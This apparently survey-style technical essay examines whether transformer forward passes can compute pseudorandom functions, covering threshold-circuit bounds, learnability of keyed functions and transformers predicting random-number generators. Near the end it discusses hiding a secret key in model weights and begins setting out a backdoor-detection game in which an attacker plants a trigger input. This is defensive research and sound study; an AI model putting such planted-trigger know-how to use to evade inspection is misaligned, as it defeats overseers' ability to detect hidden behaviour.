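AC0 circuits of size polynomial in n can simulate these small threshold gates. They split a gate's inputs into blocks of log n bits and count the ones in each block with an n-entry lookup table. Each count has about log log n bits, so the next round of tables can add many counts at once. Each round reduces the number of counts by a factor of roughly log n/log log n, and a constant number of rounds leaves one total to compare with the gate's threshold. Replacing every threshold gate this way multiplies the depth by a constant.

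For n = 2^16 and a gate with 256 inputs, the first round uses 16 tables of 65,536 entries each. Each table outputs a five-bit count, so the next round can add three counts at a time with tables of 2^15 entries.

Kharitonov used this kind of scaling in 1993 to show that AC0 functions are hard to learn if factoring is subexponentially hard. This is consistent with the Fourier bound, because n^(log n) is quasipolynomial and an adversary with quasipolynomial time can try all 2^m keys. The two-query attack does not apply either, because the circuit's size is no longer polynomial in the input length m.

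If we extend the function to n-bit inputs by ignoring all but the first m bits, the two-query attack works again, because flipping an ignored bit never changes the output. But the extended function is still a weak PRF, because polynomially many random inputs almost never include two that agree on their first m bits. So AC0 can compute a weak PRF on n-bit inputs, while a strong PRF in AC0 must have short inputs.

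### Parity gates and limits on queries

Hashing removes this restriction on strong PRFs. Viola's reduction uses a random hash function hₜ to shrink an n-bit input x to m bits, then applies the small PRF fₛ, giving fₛ(hₜ(x)). The adversary doesn't know the hash function, so it is unlikely to find two inputs with the same hash. Each bit of the hash can be a parity of input bits, which puts the whole function in AC0[2], which is AC0 with parity gates.

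AC0[2] has a similar limit on security. Razborov and Smolensky proved that every AC0[2] circuit agrees on most inputs with some polynomial modulo 2 of polylogarithmic degree. An adversary can test for such agreement with a polynomial of degree k using on the order of 2^k queries, which is quasipolynomial when k is polylogarithmic. The three-query attack on the inner product is the case k = 1.

Ball and colleagues consider an adversary that can make fewer queries than this but has subexponential time. Viola's function fails here because its small PRF has a short key that the adversary can find by exhaustive search. Ball and colleagues propose a new candidate based on TRIBES, a function that divides its input into groups and outputs 1 if some group is all ones. The candidate's key is a random invertible matrix A and a random vector b. On input x, the candidate computes Ax ⊕ b, cuts the result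 into blocks, applies TRIBES to each block and outputs the parity of the answers.

They conjecture that the function is secure against adversaries that run in subexponential time and make some fixed quasipolynomial number of queries. For a security parameter of 128, their results are consistent with a success probability of at most 2^(−128) for an adversary that makes 2^30 queries and runs in time 2^128. Their evidence is that the function resists several known kinds of attack. In particular, all its Fourier coefficients are exponentially small. There is no proof that breaking the function would solve a well-studied problem.

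Restricting the adversary's circuits instead of its queries allows a proof without the assumptions. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues, October 2026) constructs functions that small AC0[2] circuits provably cannot distinguish from random ones, even when the circuits can make queries. Each function hashes its input to a position in a long table and returns the bit stored there. A pseudorandom generator produces the table's bits from a short key. The proof does not cover adversaries that can run arbitrary polynomial-time algorithms, so it does not give a PRF in the usual sense.

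### Why PRFs obstruct lower bounds

PRFs in TC0 would also help explain why nobody can prove strong lower bounds for threshold circuits. Many such proofs identify a property that no function in the class has. Razborov and Rudich called a proof of this kind natural if an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, and at least a modest fraction of all functions have it. Suppose a natural proof existed for TC0, and TC0 also contained a PRF with subexponential security. An adversary given either the PRF or a random function could restrict it to m-bit inputs, for an m much smaller than the key length, query all 2^m of them and check the property. The restricted PRF would never have the property, but a random function would have it with probability at least 2^(−O(m)). For a suitable m, this attack would break the PRF's subexponential security.

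Naor and Reingold conclude that if factoring is sufficiently hard, no natural proof can show that a function with polynomial-size circuits lies outside TC0. Random restrictions and the polynomial method of Razborov and Smolensky are both natural proof techniques, and they prove lower bounds against AC0 and AC0[2] because those classes contain no PRFs with subexponential security. The barrier does not apply to Allender's theorem on the permanent because its proof uses the uniformity of the circuits, which cannot be determined from a truth table.

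## Whether containment in TC0 implies that one forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function

Two results from the preceding sections seem to imply that a forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF). The first is that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate every log-precision forward pass, so forward passes lie in TC0. The second is that TC0 contains PRFs if problems such as decisional Diffie–Hellman are hard.

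Containment in TC0 does not imply that one forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF), although it may be able to. Even if TC0 contains PRFs, all forward passes could lie in a part of TC0 that contains none.

Transformers whose weights are all zero except for the output bias do lie in such a part. They ignore their input, so they compute only constant functions, which are in TC0. An adversary can distinguish a constant function from a random one with twenty queries, because a random function gives the same answer to all twenty only about twice in a million attempts. These networks therefore satisfy both premises of the argument but not its conclusion.

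Li and Cotterell's *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a less artificial counterexample, which concerns unpadded transformers with constant precision, one set of weights for all lengths and no positional encodings. Svete and colleagues report that these networks are exactly as powerful as a small fragment of first-order logic, which can also be written as a temporal logic with a single operator P, meaning "at some earlier position". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that this logic cannot even express that the last symbol of a string is an a.

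If the input is a random binary key followed by a binary string x, no network in this class computes a PRF. For example, the formula P(1 ∧ P 0) is true if some 1 has a 0 before it, so once a 0 and then a 1 have appeared, it stays true whatever follows. The truth value of a formula that nests P to depth d is fixed after d successive stretches that each contain both symbols. A long random key almost always contains d such stretches, so the network gives the same answer for every x.

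Containment alone can only show that a forward pass cannot compute something. If TC0 contained no PRFs, no forward pass could compute one. A known attack shows that AC0 contains no PRF with subexponential security, so transformers with unique hard attention, which lie in AC0, cannot compute one. Nobody knows of a similar attack on TC0, and under the usual assumptions none exists, so containment in TC0 does not rule out PRFs. It does mean that a forward pass can only compute PRFs that have constant-depth threshold circuits. The functions that Ding and colleagues built in NC1 are not known to have such circuits.

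### Starting from a lower bound

The argument becomes valid if its first premise runs in the other direction, from circuits to transformers. The repaired version has four premises:

1. Transformers of some specified kind can compute every function in a certain class.
2. The class contains the evaluation map of a function family, which takes a key k and an input x to fₖ(x).
3. The functions fₖ are pseudorandom.
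4. The network has a random key that the adversary cannot see.

If all four are true, a forward pass of that kind computes a PRF. The network needs no separate security proof because it gives exactly the same outputs as fₖ. An adversary who could distinguish the network from a random function could also distinguish fₖ from a random function.

Three of the known lower bounds can serve as the first premise. With padding, the input consists of the key, then x, then polynomially many blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, on such inputs, transformers with fixed weights, averaging hard attention and log precision can compute everything in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. This class contains the evaluation map of Naor and Reingold's function if the key includes the stored powers, so one transformer can compute the map at every length. For softmax attention, London and Kanade's theorem gives a family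 of padded transformers instead of a single one.

The second route is to let the vectors grow polynomially with n, as Li and colleagues do. The vector at the last position then has room for the key, x and the value of every gate. Their theorem allows arbitrary weights at each length, but the weight matrices only copy the circuit's wiring, so a machine with logarithmic memory can write them out if it can print the circuit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) contains the matching upper bound. If a machine with logarithmic memory can compute the weights, a transformer of constant depth and polynomial width is in L-uniform TC0, because the circuit can contain the weights as constants.

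The third route puts a description of the PRF's circuit into the prompt, along with the key and x. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 version of this construction, the gates may appear in any order. Every gate starts with the value "undefined", and a block of two layers gives a gate its value once all its arguments have theirs. Repeating the block d times evaluates any circuit of depth d. The same network evaluates every such circuit, so nothing in its weights is specific to PRFs, and it computes a PRF only in the sense that an interpreter computes whatever program it receives.

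In this approach, the adversary must be able to choose x but not the rest of the prompt. If it could also choose the rest, it could learn the key one bit at a time by replacing the circuit with ones that output bits of the key.

| Route | Source of the lower bound | What grows with n | Where the key can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, fixed weights | Merrill and Sabharwal | Blank tokens | In the input |
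| Padding, weights that vary with n | London and Kanade | Blank tokens, vectors and weights | In the input, or in the parameters if they are arbitrary |
| Growing width | Li and colleagues | Vectors and weights | In the input, or in the parameters if they are arbitrary |
| Circuit in the prompt | Merrill and Sabharwal | The description of the circuit | In the input, as separate tokens or as constants in the circuit |

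### How well the premises hold

Each lower bound is proved for a particular kind of network. The padding theorem for fixed weights uses averaging hard attention. Merrill and Sabharwal note that low-temperature softmax attention approximates this at any fixed length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer strings. Nobody has proved the same theorem for a softmax transformer whose weights and temperature stay the same at every input length.

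The second premise depends on the form of the key. Naor and Reingold's function is known to be in TC0 only if its key includes the stored powers. At one bit per token, a 64-kilobyte table of powers would take up more than half a million tokens before x. Qian's function works from the plain key, but it is only a weak PRF.

A PRF only has to output one bit, which one forward pass can produce. To get a longer output, we can treat part of x as a counter and run the network once for each bit.

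The weakest premise is that the functions are pseudorandom, which no one has proved. The conclusion therefore depends on a hardness assumption, regardless of how the lower bound is obtained. For Naor and Reingold's function, the conclusion also fails if the adversary has a large quantum computer.

### Constant precision and AC0

The same repair works at constant precision, with AC0 in place of TC0. Svete and colleagues proved that L-uniform families of padded constant-precision transformers compute every function in L-uniform AC0 if their vectors have at least on the order of log n coordinates. If uniform TC0 contains a PRF with subexponential security, AC0 contains one whose key and input have polylogarithmic length. In that case, these transformers can also compute a PRF, but a weaker one.

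Suppose the original PRF withstands adversaries that run for 2^√m steps, where m is the length of its key and input. At n = 2^20, the construction sets m to (log n)⁴ = 160,000, so the function withstands adversaries that run for 2^400 steps.

If the machine rounds after every addition, these transformers lie in AC0, where the Fourier attack works. That containment is enough to show that no other design can reach subexponential security.

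If the transformer instead averages exactly and rounds once, the AC0 bound no longer applies, but an adversary can distinguish it from a random function using the same swap that showed the limits of Chiang, Cholak and Pillay's counting logic. The adversary queries x, then swaps two different symbols of x that are M positions apart, where M is the product of the divisors in the transformer's formula, and queries the result. The transformer always gives the same answer to both queries, whereas a random function gives different answers half the time. So no single transformer covered by this logic computes a strong PRF, even though some compute majority.

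### Transformers without padding

The first premise probably fails for ordinary forward passes, which have no blank tokens, no circuit in the prompt, and no vectors whose width grows polynomially with the length of the text. With arbitrary weights, such transformers provably cannot compute some functions in non-uniform TC0, and Svete and colleagues conjecture the same for uniform families. But the argument only requires that transformers compute one PRF, and a PRF can remain secure while reading only a small part of its input.

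An unpadded transformer can therefore apply the PRF to its first few tokens and use the other positions as workspace. The argument below is derived from the padding theorems and is not itself a published theorem.

Suppose an L-uniform family of padded transformers computes the evaluation map of a PRF using at most m^k − m blank tokens, where m is the combined length of the key and x, and k is fixed. On an ordinary input of n tokens, let m be n^(1/k), rounded down. The first m tokens contain the key and x, and the remaining positions serve as padding. For example, if n = 10⁶ and k = 3, then m is 100, which leaves 999,900 positions for the 100³ − 100 that the padded network may need.

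Those positions hold ordinary tokens instead of blanks, and their content must not affect the answer. One extra layer at the start can erase it. Let the word embedding have a coordinate e for each symbol, which is 1 if the token is that symbol and 0 otherwise. Let the positional encoding contain a flag g, which is 0 at the first m positions and 1 at all later ones. A machine with logarithmic memory can compute this flag, because it only has to compare i^k with n at position i. The attention step of the extra layer adds nothing, and its feedforward step adds

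ReLU(e − g) − ReLU(e)

to each symbol's coordinate. At position 50, g is 0, so the two terms cancel and the token stays as it was. At position 5,000, g is 1, so the first term is 0 and the sum is −e, which sets the coordinate to zero. The layer also adds g to the coordinate that stands for a blank. After this layer, every position beyond the hundredth holds the vector of a blank token, whatever token was there before. The layers of the padded network can then run unchanged.

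Most values of n leave some positions unused. At n = 1,020,000, m is still 100, because 101³ is 1,030,301, and the padded network does not need the last 20,000 positions. Attending to them would distort the heads' averages, so each head adds a large negative number to their scores. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same method in a proof about combining two transformers, to keep heads from reading unwanted tokens. A final layer copies the answer from position 1,000,000 to the last position.

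The padded network for length m needs only O(log m) bits per number, and given n, a machine can compute m and write out that network's weights and encodings. This gives an L-uniform family of unpadded log-precision transformers whose vectors can have constant length. Security carries over because n is only about m^k. An adversary that runs in time polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in m, and a bound of 2^(m^c) becomes about 2^(n^(c/k)), which is still subexponential.

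This is consistent with the limits on unpadded transformers, which come from functions that need many more than n gates on n tokens. A PRF on the first m tokens can have a circuit small enough for the available positions. The derivation also works at constant precision, with vectors of logarithmic length and the weaker PRF from AC0.

The function is a strong PRF on its short input but only a weak PRF on the whole text, because an adversary could change an ignored token and see that the output stays the same. The AC0 function that ignores most of its input bits has the same weakness. Hashing the text first would again solve this, but a simple hash from a million bits to 100 takes 10⁸ products, or 100 per position, and the derivation doesn't allow for that many.

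The exponent k = 3 is also only an illustration. If the padded network needs about m¹⁰ tokens, a text of a million tokens has room for a PRF on only three of them, and a PRF on 100 tokens requires a text of 10²⁰ tokens. Even with k = 3, the key and x share 100 tokens in a million-token text, so a 50-bit key would leave 50 bits for x, and an ordinary computer can try all 2^50 keys. The derivation proves that the function exists for large n, but doesn't make it practical at any length current models read.

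### Where the secret key can be

The weights of one fixed transformer cannot contain the key of a PRF. If the weights take up B bits in total, they can define at most 2^B different functions, and B does not grow with the input length. An adversary can query B + 20 inputs and compare the answers with those of all 2^B possible networks. A random function agrees with at least one of these networks on every queried input with probability at most 2^(−20), so the adversary can almost always tell the transformer from a random function. The attack takes polynomial time because 2^B, though very large, is constant.

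A weight with infinitely many random digits does not get around this limit at log precision, because the network can use only O(log n) of the digits, which leaves polynomially many possibilities for the adversary to try. At polynomial precision, the weight could hold a long enough key, but no algorithm could compute its digits. They would therefore be advice, and the theorems that place transformers in uniform TC0 exclude such weights.

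In an L-uniform family the parameters grow with n, so they can hold a longer key. But the key would not be secret, because anyone who knows n can run the machines that compute the weights and the positional encodings. Hiding the machines' programs would not help, because a PRF must be secure against every efficient adversary, including one that has the programs built in.

The secret key must therefore be in the input or in parameters that no public algorithm determines. If it is in the input, each query is a new forward pass on the same key tokens followed by a new x, and the adversary sees only x and the output. If it is in the parameters, someone draws a random key for each length n and writes it into the weights or the positional encodings. Li and colleagues' theorem allows such parameters, as does the non-uniform version of London and Kanade's.

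For the same reason, "a PRF in uniform TC0" refers to the evaluation map, not to the function obtained by fixing the key. In the small example of Naor and Reingold's function, the evaluation map takes the key (3, 5, 7, 2) and the input 101 to the output 3. The map is a single function of two arguments, and a simple algorithm can construct circuits for it at every length. Qian states explicitly that the circuits evaluate the key and the input jointly.

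Suppose we draw a random key for each length and let g be the function of x alone that these keys define. The function g is in non-uniform TC0, because each circuit can contain its key as constants. But with probability 1, g is not in uniform TC0, or even in P. Take any polynomial-time algorithm A. At large lengths, the probability that fₖ agrees with A on all inputs is negligible for a random key k. Otherwise an adversary could break the PRF by checking whether the answers to its queries match those of A. So the probability that A agrees with g at every length is zero. There are only countably many algorithms, so the probability that any of them computes g is also zero.

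### The objection that a real model is one finite function

A deployed model has fixed weights and a limit on input length, so it computes one function on a finite set of strings. A lookup table can compute any such function, so the function is trivially in AC0. The definition of a PRF does not apply to it, since "polynomial time" and "negligible" describe behavior as lengths grow without bound. One could therefore object that neither the TC0 theorems nor the cryptographic results concern real models.

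The objection is correct about the classes, but most of the theorems have versions with explicit sizes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the upper bound separately for each input length n. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any randomised threshold circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s achieves on inputs of length n. For every transformer, there are constants d and s such that one forward pass cannot exceed this ceiling at any length.

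The TC0 upper bound may be uninformative at ordinary input lengths, since a circuit with n^s gates can be very large. Still, He and colleagues saw the predicted limit at short lengths when they trained small transformers to multiply sequences of 8 to 128 elements of a finite group. Without intermediate steps, the networks were accurate up to a length that increased with the number of layers. Beyond that length, their accuracy fell to the predicted ceiling.

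The objection is weaker against lower bounds. A construction that works for every n also works for any particular n, and we can calculate the size of the resulting network. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (Domunco, Draguns and colleagues, 2026) does this for Keccak, the family of functions behind the SHA-3 hash standard. Such a hash function can serve as a PRF if part of its input is a secret key.

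Their compiler turns each round of Keccak into six layers of threshold gates and adds one layer each for the input and the output, so the standard 24 rounds take 6 · 24 + 2 = 146 layers. The widest layer has 275w gates, where w is the word length in bits, or 17,600 gates for the standard 64-bit words. In the simplest translation to a transformer, a single token's vector holds all the values, and each feedforward step evaluates one layer. The compiled test cases used shorter words, and another compiler could give different constants.

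Longer messages need more layers, because Keccak processes its input one block at a time. Ten blocks at 24 rounds take 1,462 layers by Domunco and colleagues' formula. But a PRF does not need long messages. A 256-bit key and a 128-bit input fit together into one block of SHA3-256, which holds 1,088 bits.

The security claim would also have to be concrete. An asymptotic assumption about factoring or lattices is consistent with an easy attack at any particular key length, so it guarantees nothing about one network. A concrete claim would state specific bounds, for example that no attack on the keyed function that takes fewer than 2^100 steps has an advantage above one in a million. Cryptographers make such claims about real ciphers and hash functions, and base them on years of failed attacks rather than on a reduction from another problem.

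At a fixed size, the key can also be stored in the weights. The argument that a fixed transformer has no room for the key assumed that the key grows with n, but a 256-bit key fits in sixteen 16-bit weights. Trying every possible network is no longer a practical attack, because a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹³ parameter bits, which gives 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible networks. The key could stay hidden from people who can only query the model, but not necessarily from anyone who can read its weights.

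## What the theorems say about trained models

The proof of a lower bound shows that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them. Training may never find those weights, and someone who inspects the trained network may not be able to tell what it computes. Under standard assumptions, a forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF), but no efficient training method can recover a PRF with a secret key from its inputs and outputs. A PRF's security covers only adversaries who query the function, so it doesn't determine what someone could find by inspecting the weights.

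### Learning from examples alone

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the standard model of learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs x with their labels f(x), where f is an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis that agrees with f on nearly all inputs. The hypothesis can be any program that runs quickly, even one outside the class.

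No efficient learner can do this for a PRF, because an adversary could use it to distinguish the PRF from a truly random function. The adversary collects examples from the black box, runs the learner on them, tests the hypothesis on a fresh random input, and outputs 1 if the prediction is right. If the box holds a truly random function, the fresh label is an independent random bit, so the prediction is right half the time. If the prediction is right 60% of the time for the PRF, the adversary has an advantage of 0.1. The adversary uses only random inputs, so the argument also applies to weak PRFs.

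Gradient descent is a learner in this sense. It computes gradients on batches of examples and adjusts the weights, which takes polynomial time if the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial. The argument holds for any architecture, loss function and initial weights. If no attack of fewer than 2^100 steps on some keyed function has an advantage above one in a million, then a network trained with 10^26 operations (about 2^86 steps) would predict fresh output bits correctly at most 50.0001% of the time.

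The obstacle is computing time, because a modest number of examples is enough to determine the function. Take a PRF with a 256-bit key and one output bit. A wrong key whose function differs from the right one on at least 1% of inputs matches 20,000 random examples with probability at most 0.99^20,000. Even with 2^256 possible keys, the chance that any such key matches all the examples is far below one in a million. A learner with unlimited time could therefore try every key and keep one that fits. Servedio notes that polynomially many examples are enough to learn any polynomial-size circuit this way, and that the search would take only polynomial time if P = NP.

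Even shallow circuits and networks can be hard to learn. According to Servedio, no efficient algorithm can learn majority circuits of depth five if factoring is hard enough. Qian proves a similar result for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, which are similar to a transformer's feedforward step. If the lattice problems behind Qian's weak PRF are hard for quantum computers, no efficient quantum algorithm can learn all such networks from uniformly random points on a grid, even when every label is correct. Many older hardness results rule out only learners that succeed on every input distribution, so they leave open whether learning from uniformly random inputs is easy.

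In weaker circuit classes, the attacks on PRFs are also learning algorithms. The Fourier attack on AC0 learns any AC0 function from random examples in quasipolynomial time. Servedio also describes an algorithm by Carmosino and colleagues that learns AC0 circuits with parity gates in quasipolynomial time if it can choose its inputs. They built it from a natural proof, the kind of lower-bound proof that PRFs in TC0 would rule out for TC0. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves more generally that if a typical circuit class contains no PRFs, then there are circuits that learn it. The proof gives no efficient way to find those circuits.

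### Training with more than examples

The theorem covers a learner that sees only the inputs and outputs of a function with a secret key. Someone who knows the key can set the weights directly, and researchers have built cryptographic functions into transformer weights by hand.

The theorem also does not cover training on examples that include the key. The target is then the evaluation map, a single public function, so a learner could have it built in and ignore the examples. Gradient descent might still fail to find the map, but not because the PRF is secure. The theorem does not cover a network trained to produce its own random-looking outputs either, since that network does not have to match a particular function.

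Showing the learner intermediate steps can make a hard function easy to learn. In the small example of Naor and Reingold's function, the outputs on 000 and 100 are 8 and 16. With realistic numbers, finding the secret a₁ from two such outputs means computing a discrete logarithm. If the examples also showed the exponents, 3 and 4, the learner could divide 4 by 3 modulo 11 and find that a₁ is 5. These steps reveal the key, so the function is no longer pseudorandom to anyone who sees them.

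*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end learning, in which the learner sees only the final answer of a chain of generated tokens, from learning with chain-of-thought supervision, in which it sees the whole chain. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) studies the case where the same function produces every token, as in a transformer with fixed parameters. A learner that sees a whole chain of T tokens therefore gets T examples of that function. If each step only evaluates a gate or looks up a small table, the function can be easy to learn even though the map from the question to the final answer is not easy to learn.

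*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that with this supervision the bound on a learner's mistakes does not grow with the length of the chain. The theorem does not bound the learner's running time. Learning a PRF is hard because of the computation required, not the number of examples, so intermediate steps help only if they make that computation easier.

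Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on a much simpler task, deciding whether a graph contains a given edge. The transformers failed to learn it when training used only the final answer, but could learn it with feedback on every edge.

### Transformers that predict random-number generators

Much ordinary software gets its random numbers from generators that nobody designed to withstand an adversary. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by

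xₜ₊₁ = (a · xₜ + c) mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. When the models were trained and tested on the same modulus m, they succeeded on values of a and c not seen in training, for m up to 2^32. At m = 2,048, one layer with one attention head was enough. When the modulus was also new, the models needed at least three layers and succeeded for m up to 2^16.

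The trained networks exploit a known weakness. If m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values, the k lowest binary digits repeat every 2^k steps. With m = 8, a = 5 and c = 3, for example, the sequence is

0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1

The numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders modulo 4 are 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1. To predict the fifth number, a model can look back four places to the first number, 0, copy its two lowest binary digits and compute only the third digit. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the context becomes long enough to copy one more digit.

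Permuted congruential generators update a hidden number x to ax + c mod m, then hide the pattern this leaves by shifting, combining, rotating and cutting the number's bits before output. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models of up to about 50 million parameters on these generators. The models learned to predict sequences with values of a and c not seen in training, for moduli up to 2^22. In a simpler variant with m = 2^16 that output only the top bit of the hidden number, a model predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

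Training became harder as the modulus grew. At m = 2^20, a model that started from random weights reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th number after 75,000 steps. Models that started from weights trained on a smaller modulus learned the task. The architecture could represent a solution in both cases, but gradient descent from random weights did not find one within the training budget.

None of this undermines the security of a PRF, since these generators have no proof that predicting them is hard, and some have known attacks. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack on the 128-bit generator that the Python library NumPy uses by default. If the attacker knows the multiplier a, it recovers the hidden state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, is weaker. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability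 Analysis* (2026) notes that 624 outputs are enough to predict the rest without the seed, and that each new value depends on only three earlier ones.

The models' own method would also be too slow to count as an efficient attack. Exceeding 90% accuracy on a permuted generator required a context of about ½√m numbers, or 1,024 numbers at m = 2^22. A hidden state of b bits gives m = 2^b, so the required context grows exponentially in b, as 2^(b/2). If the trend continued up to NumPy's generator, a model would need a context of 2^63 numbers, or about 9 × 10^18.

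These models learn in context, working out the hidden parameters of each new sequence as they read it, with their weights fixed. A PRF is secure against this kind of learning too. An adversary can train a model on outputs from as many practice keys as it likes and then show the model examples from the secret key, but the whole procedure is one efficient algorithm, so it must also fail. Tao and Barkeshli leave testing transformers on cryptographically secure generators to future work.

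### How well TC0 predicts what training finds

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including AC0 and TC0, on 19 tasks. They classified each task as easy or hard under each theory, then ran three kinds of experiment. In the first, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols and tested them at the same length. In the second, they trained on lengths up to 32 and tested up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. They counted a task as solved at a given length if the model scored at least 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

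Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. By the TC0 criterion, a task is easy if constant-depth threshold circuits can solve it, which is true of 17 of the 19 tasks. The table splits the TC0 results by type of prediction.

| Experiment | "Easy" predictions that held | "Hard" predictions that held |
|---|---|---|
| Same length in training and testing | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
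| Longer inputs in testing | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| Pretrained models without reasoning | 2 of 15 | 2 of 2 |

The failures in the middle column don't contradict any theorem, because a task's membership in TC0 means only that the upper bound doesn't rule it out. Only the two "hard" predictions follow from the bound. They concern whether a path joins two points of a directed or undirected graph, and they depend on unproved separations between complexity classes.

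Predictions that a task would be hard were also easier to get right, because the models failed most of the tasks. Predicting that every task was hard would have been right for 11 of 19 tasks in the first experiment, 10 of 16 in the second and 15 of 17 in the third. The predictions based on TC0 were right for 10, 8 and 4 tasks, respectively. The experiments therefore show more about how little the TC0 bound predicts of what training achieves than about whether the bound is correct.

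The clearest case is parity, which a threshold circuit of depth three computes but the small transformers failed to learn. With 65,536 eight-bit training examples, training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% over five runs. A lookup table with 256 entries, one for each eight-bit string, would have been enough. Theories based on AC0 cannot explain this failure at length eight. They predict that parity is hard because circuits without counting cannot express it, but that limit appears only as inputs grow.

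Altabaa and colleagues think a theory by Hahn and Rofin comes closer to the real cause. The theory is based on how many input bits, on average, would change the output if flipped. This number is n for parity and on the order of √n for majority. Hahn and Rofin showed that if a function is as sensitive to its input as parity is, a network that computes it is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weight settings that work are then isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to reach. The theory also fits the transformers' success on majority.

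A strong PRF is nearly as sensitive as parity. Flipping a given bit of a random input must change the output about half the time, because otherwise two queries could distinguish the function from a random one. On average, then, there are about n/2 bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Gradient descent would therefore probably struggle even when the PRF's security is no obstacle, such as when the key is part of the input. Parity also shows that gradient descent can fail where other efficient methods succeed. If the labels are the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, solving linear equations finds the subset from little more than n examples.

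### A constant number of passes

A model that writes a few tokens before it answers makes more than one forward pass. He and colleagues prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can still compute any fixed number of passes. Their lemma covers procedures with a constant number of stages, where each stage either runs the transformer or applies another constant-depth circuit to the input and the earlier results.

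The proof joins the circuits end to end. One forward pass has a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, and so does the step that samples a token from the resulting probabilities. The sampling circuit adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token whose running total exceeds a random number. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the random number 0.6 selects the second token. Joining q stages adds their depths and their sizes, so the depth remains constant if q does not grow with the input.

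The result also holds if each forward pass sends a vector to the next instead of a token, as long as the vector has polynomially many numbers of O(log n) bits. So if a PRF lies outside TC0, even with random bits and advice, a transformer cannot compute it at every length with ten extra tokens or ten rounds of hidden reasoning, and the number of steps has to grow with the input length.

He et al. tested this with experiments on multiplying n elements of a finite group. Three of the groups have 60 elements, so guessing is right 1.67% of the time. One of these is A5, the group of rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The problem for A5 is complete for NC1, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, constant-depth threshold circuits do hardly better than guessing on long random inputs. (For this to hold at every large length, He et al. assume a slightly stronger version of the inequality.)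 For the other two groups, Z60 and A4 × Z5, such circuits can always find the product.

The table shows how four-layer transformers did on these three groups at n = 128 when they had to answer without writing any steps.

| Group | Best accuracy for constant-depth circuits | Accuracy of the trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Z60 (addition modulo 60) | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| A5 | about 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | about 1/60 |

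The models had learned only the part of the product that does not depend on the order of the elements. This part determines the whole product in Z60 but gives no information about it in A5. In A4 × Z5 it narrows the 60 possible answers to four, so a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. A suitable circuit exists for computing the full product in A4 × Z5, but the models did not learn it in training, just as with parity.

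As expected, deeper models handled longer sequences. On A5, accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, but was still 88.6% at 64 with eight. The models saw the correct running product at every position during training, so a lack of feedback did not cause the collapse. They could track the product of a prefix of up to about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

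Models that wrote out every running product were right on all the A5 test inputs at every length up to 128. When He et al. replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. They present this as a match with the theoretical limit, but models trained to write steps also fell to chance on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where that limit is 100%. The drop therefore shows that the models relied on their written steps, but it doesn't show that a single pass couldn't replace those steps.

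The TC0 bound cannot explain two other results. Models that wrote only every k-th running product stayed at chance, although for k = 2 each step needs only a fixed table of 60³ entries. The larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, scored at most 3% without written steps even on four elements, and did no better on the two easier groups. The A5 experiments without written steps fit the bound best, but they cover lengths only up to 128 and do not show whether the limit is specific to TC0 or a more general limit on what a few layers can do.

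### What someone who reads the weights can find

Pseudorandomness alone does not protect against an inspector who has a network's weights. The inspector can stop the computation halfway, look at intermediate values and search for the key. If a designer copied a circuit into the weights without disguising it, the key is among the constants, and anyone who finds it can predict every output.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study a related problem, whether a defender can detect a change that someone has planted in a function. They define it as a game:

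1. An attacker chooses a function f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

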